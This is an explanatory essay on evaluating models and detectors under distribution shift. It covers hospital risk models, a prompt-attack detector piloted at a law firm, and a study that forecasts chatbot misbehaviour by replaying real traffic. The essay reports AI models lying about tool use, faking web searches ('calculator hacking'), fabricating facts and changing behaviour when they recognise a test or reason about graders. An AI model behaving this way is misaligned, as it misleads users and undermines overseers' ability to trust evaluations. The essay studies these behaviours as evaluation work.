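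Performance sometimes falls only slightly at a new hospital. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* describes a simple model that predicts death among 1,782 patients from four hospitals. Its AUC was 0.769 on the patients it was trained on and 0.753 when the researchers held out each hospital in turn. The difference of 0.016 probably overstates the effect of a new hospital, because models normally do somewhat worse on any patients outside their training data. For one held-out hospital, the AUC was 0.777, higher than on the training data. The four hospitals are in the same city, and the stage of a cancer is likely to mean much the same in each of them. A model that relies on such information is likely to lose less performance at a new hospital than one that can pick up a hospital's equipment or record-keeping habits.

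A model's AUC can also stay stable while its predicted risks become less accurate, which matters to doctors. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unmodified model on 152 later patients. The AUC was still 0.88, but the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. The calibration slope, which compares the spread of predicted risks with that of the actual risks and should be 1, was 0.58. The later patients did not differ significantly from the earlier ones in the outcome or in any of the six predictors. A hospital that monitored only those variables and the AUC would have missed the problem. A nurse who acted on every predicted risk above 50% would have treated some patients unnecessarily.

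### Keeping the measures apart

These results don't give a single typical drop in performance because the studies measured different things. Even two AUCs are only partly comparable, because the "familiar" baseline score may come from the training data itself, a held-out portion of it, or a different model trained on the target setting.

| Study | What was new | Measure | Familiar setting | New setting |
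|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seegmiller and Preum | Later months | Comparisons lost to a model with newer data | No control | 44% |
| Seegmiller and Preum | User group or region | Comparisons lost to a model trained on the target group | No control | 87–88% |
| *Behavior Beyond Text* | Tools | Requests refused in chat but handled unsafely with tools | Does not apply | Up to 66% |
| *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* | Independent evaluations | Average gain over a baseline | Does not apply | +9.1 points |
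| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception in role play | AUC | 0.95–1.00 | 0.55–0.71 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Real conversations, high stakes | Detection rate at 1% false positives, attention probe | 94.4% | 7.3% |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten deception datasets | AUC | At least 0.993 on nine of ten, with a probe trained on each | 0.37–0.98, with one probe for all |
| Kumar | Another kind of deception | AUC | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15–0.87 |
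| *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* | Hospital | AUC | 0.769, on the training patients | 0.753 |
| *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* | Later patients | Calibration slope (ideal value 1) | Not compared here | 0.58 |

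## Testing on traffic from the deployment

If the law firm's traffic is unlike anything the company has collected, holding out one of the four current customers can't show how well the detector will work at the firm. The company then has to test on some of the firm's own traffic, which it can do in three ways.

| Method | What the company does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the detector on messages that the firm's AI system has already received | Changes since the recording, and how people react to alarms |
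| Silent running | Runs the detector on live messages beside the existing system, without anyone acting on its alarms | How people react to alarms |
| Limited pilot | Lets the alarms take effect for one team or a small share of messages | Other teams and rare events |

Replay suits a detector because the firm's staff would have sent the same messages whichever detector was running. It is less exact for a chat model, because the model may write a different reply from the recorded one, but the user's next recorded message still responds to the old reply. Silent running can also reveal faults that don't show up in a recording, such as missing fields or delays at busy times.

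Only a pilot shows how people respond to the detector. Staff may reword harmless messages after a false alarm, and attackers may change their approach after a block. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes that some failures inevitably appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use. But once the detector blocks a message, the company can no longer see whether that message would have done any harm, so it should first run the detector without alerts or blocks.

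With any of these methods, the company can write down the results it expects and compare them with the actual ones later. Otherwise, almost any result can seem in hindsight to be roughly what the company expected.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, combined replay with written forecasts. They wanted to predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in ChatGPT, and used five steps:

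1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Count how often each tracked kind occurs, using automated graders with fixed instructions, and record these rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

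The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues took about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The first simulation used the GPT-5 conversations, which left three releases to forecast. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and invented tool results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the new forecasts were still blind, but they came too late to inform the release decision.

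The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right on all four.

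The gap is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism, where the baseline found no violations by any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7. When smaller changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

### How large the rate errors were

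OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures errors in its forecast rates as ratios. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The paper reports that this was the median error across the releases and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

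| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall sharply, but it tripled.

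Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. The comparison on those 11 favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times for each of them. A developer also can't know beforehand which rates will change.

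To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live product, and has since corrected this.

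The detector company can run the same check by replaying last month's bank traffic and comparing the scores with the live detector's. If the same detector version gives different scores, the replay software has a fault that would also distort the law firm's results.

### The rarest behaviour a sample can show

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs at rate *r*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent messages is

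1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 200,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case. For a 95% chance, the sample has to be about three times as large, or 3 / *r*, where *r* is the failure rate. A disastrous failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Detecting a new kind of misbehaviour requires more cases. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed their automated search would find anything occurring at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which gave a limit of about 1 in 35,000. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is limited evidence that it would find other kinds, because calculator hacking is only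 one behaviour and was fairly common.

### When a model recognises the test

A chat model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Holding out data doesn't solve this problem, because the training data, the test data or both may look artificial. Replayed conversations should look more natural, since real users wrote them.

To check this, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as real use or a test, searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and looked for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

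| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Purpose-built alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The simulation is much closer to real traffic than any purpose-built test. But the simulated conversations were GPT-5.2's own, so the earlier replies were in its style. A new model would continue conversations begun by another model, which might look less natural to it. In a forum thread on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that tool errors make models suspect they are being tested, and that this is why the simulation's rates are slightly below those of real traffic.

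OpenAI had chosen the challenging prompts for being difficult, which is a more likely reason for their worse forecasts than the model recognising a test. Test recognition probably doesn't explain the result, because those prompts also came from real conversations and recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

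### Simulating tools

Replay is harder for an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, and it is often impossible to rebuild every file, website and database as it was at the time.

OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 acted as the agent and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original record, a copy of the code from the date of that record, a database of past tool responses and read-only network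 services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a promising result, but the judge and the simulator were the same model and may have the same blind spots. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but does not compare them with what happened after release.

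OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that the two models differed by a factor of two to three in realistic work settings, but that misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to zero in a test modelled on an earlier security incident. That test alone would have suggested a much greater improvement than the realistic ones.

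### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024 that LENS also used. The average error factor rose from 1.75 with recent private traffic to 2.44 with WildChat. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

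Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains few situations in which these six kinds could occur.

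WildChat is the closest thing in the study to a new source, since its users and period both differ from those of the real traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat were still useful for ordinary chat, but its users also used OpenAI models for general purposes, so the change was smaller than a move to a law firm's document system would be.

### What the simulation holds out

The main experiment holds out the model version and the time period, but the product stays the same. Many of the users are probably the same too, because people who used ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 could keep using it with GPT-5.4. This design is right for OpenAI's purpose, just as a time split is right for the detector company's existing customers.

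However, its success doesn't show that the forecasts would be accurate in a new setting. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and companies that connect to the models through their own software. A law firm's use could fall into several of these groups. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in a model's capabilities.

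The forecasts and the outcomes also rely on the same graders. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer choosing between detectors may only need to know which one will work best, and a benchmark could rank them correctly even if all their scores are too high. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks by their predictive validity, how well a ranking on the benchmark predicts the ranking on other data. It measures this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

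They propose three tests, in order of increasing shift:

- Held-out scenarios: split the benchmark at random and compare the rankings on the two parts. Patel and colleagues consider a good result here uninformative, but a bad one damning.
- Transfer between subsets: rank the systems on all but one part of the benchmark, test the ranking on the remaining part, and repeat for each part. In a benchmark of industrial maintenance, for example, a ranking based on chillers and compressors should predict the ranking on hydraulic pumps.
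- Adversarial rewording: keep the task the same but paraphrase it, rename the equipment, express the dates differently or add irrelevant details.

Patel and colleagues will treat their criticism of current leaderboards as well supported only if the correlation is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests and three other conditions are met. They have not yet run the experiment. Their main evidence so far is a competition with 149 teams, in which organisers compared public rankings with rankings on hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for carrying out tasks (13 teams). With so few teams, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. In planning, average scores also fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks, so public scores can be too high even when the ranking partly holds.

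A weakness of the fixed limit of 0.85 is that chance can reorder systems that are almost equally good, even without any shift. Twenty planning teams shared only eight different public scores, so many were tied. An evaluator could use the held-out scenarios to estimate how much reordering chance causes, then check whether the other two tests cause more.

Rankings sometimes agree across very different tests. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often GPT-5.4 found a problem in their replies to WildChat prompts. For 11 models, this ranking had a correlation of 0.973 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. Newer models did better in both, which makes agreement easier than it would be among models of the same age.

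All three proposed tests use data from within one benchmark, and Patel and colleagues accept that they have no data linking their rankings to results in real deployments. Such tests could help the detector company choose which version to offer the law firm, but they can't show how many false alarms the firm will get.

### A procedure for the law firm

The company can combine source splits, a written forecast and a pilot in five steps. The numbers here are invented and are based on staff sending the company's AI system about 1,000 messages per working day.

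To estimate the false-positive rate for a new customer, the company holds out each current customer in turn, with the threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the rates for the held-out customers are 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%. Calculated on the logit scale, the central estimate for a new customer is about 2.5%, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.2% to 28%.

**2. The company writes the forecast.** It records this estimate, a similar one for the detection rate, the detector version, the threshold, the labelling rules and the test dates. It also records which rates the firm can accept, because a false positive rate of 20% would be within the interval but would mean 200 false alarms a day. Suppose the firm will accept a false positive rate of at most 5% and wants the detector to catch at least 60% of attacks.

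**3. Silent run and labelled sample.** The detector scores the firm's live messages for two weeks or 10,000 messages. Since a law firm's messages are confidential, the firm may have to run the detector on its own computers, label the sample itself and share only the totals.

Suppose the detector raises 407 alarms and the firm's staff find that 7 are real attacks. The other 400 are false, which gives a false-positive rate of about 4%. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because any missed attacks are among the 9,593 messages that raised no alarm. If the staff label 600 of these at random and find no attacks, attacks could still make up as much as 3 / 600, or 0.5%, of the 9,593. That would be about 48 missed attacks, so the detector may have caught anywhere from 13% to all of the attacks.

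The company should therefore also add test attacks to a copy of the firm's traffic and mark them in its own records. If several people write 100 attacks in the firm's usual formats and the detector catches 65, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, or more if many of the attacks share a template. This catch rate measures performance on attacks the testers thought of, so the company should report it separately from the rate for natural attacks.

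**4. Comparison with the forecast.** The false-positive rate of 4% is higher than the central estimate of 2.5%, but it is well within the interval and below the firm's limit. The detection rate of 65% on test attacks is above the 60% that the firm wants, but the margin is too small to be sure that the true rate is also above 60%.

**5. Apply a rule chosen before the test.** The table gives one possible rule.

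| Result of the silent run | Likely reason | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates are acceptable | The detector works about as well as hoped | Start a limited pilot with one team |
| One rate is unacceptable, but another threshold would fix it | The firm's language raises or lowers most scores | Recalibrate, then run silently for another week |
| No threshold makes both rates acceptable | The detector ranks the firm's messages poorly | Stop, and retrain with some of the firm's messages |
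| The firm often disagrees with the company's labels | The firm has a different view of what counts as an attack | Stop, agree on the labelling rules and label the sample again |

The company should judge success only on the planned date. If it checks every day and stops as soon as the results look good, it will partly be selecting for luck. It can still stop early for bad results under a rule set beforehand, such as stopping if the first 1,000 messages produce more than 70 false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the highest the company accepts, this would happen well under 1% of the time.

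The company needs few labels to recalibrate for fewer false alarms when attacks are rare. To get a false-positive rate of about 2%, it can set the threshold to flag the 200 highest-scoring messages of the 10,000. If ten of the 10,000 are attacks, the false-positive rate will be between 1.9% and 2.0%, however many of the ten are flagged. But a higher threshold will also miss more attacks, so the company has to measure again how many of the test attacks are still caught.

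Once the company has used the firm's messages to choose a threshold, the firm is no longer a new source. The next test should use later messages from the firm, which makes it a time split. During the live pilot, the company can keep the early-stopping rule and add a rule for harm, such as pausing the pilot if a block stops urgent client work. If the firm later connects a new document system, the company should return to silent running for messages that arrive through it.

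The company should also keep its forecasts after the pilot ends. After ten new customers, nine or ten of the actual false-positive rates should have fallen inside their 95% intervals. If only six have, the intervals are too narrow, and the company should widen them before forecasting the rate for the next customer.
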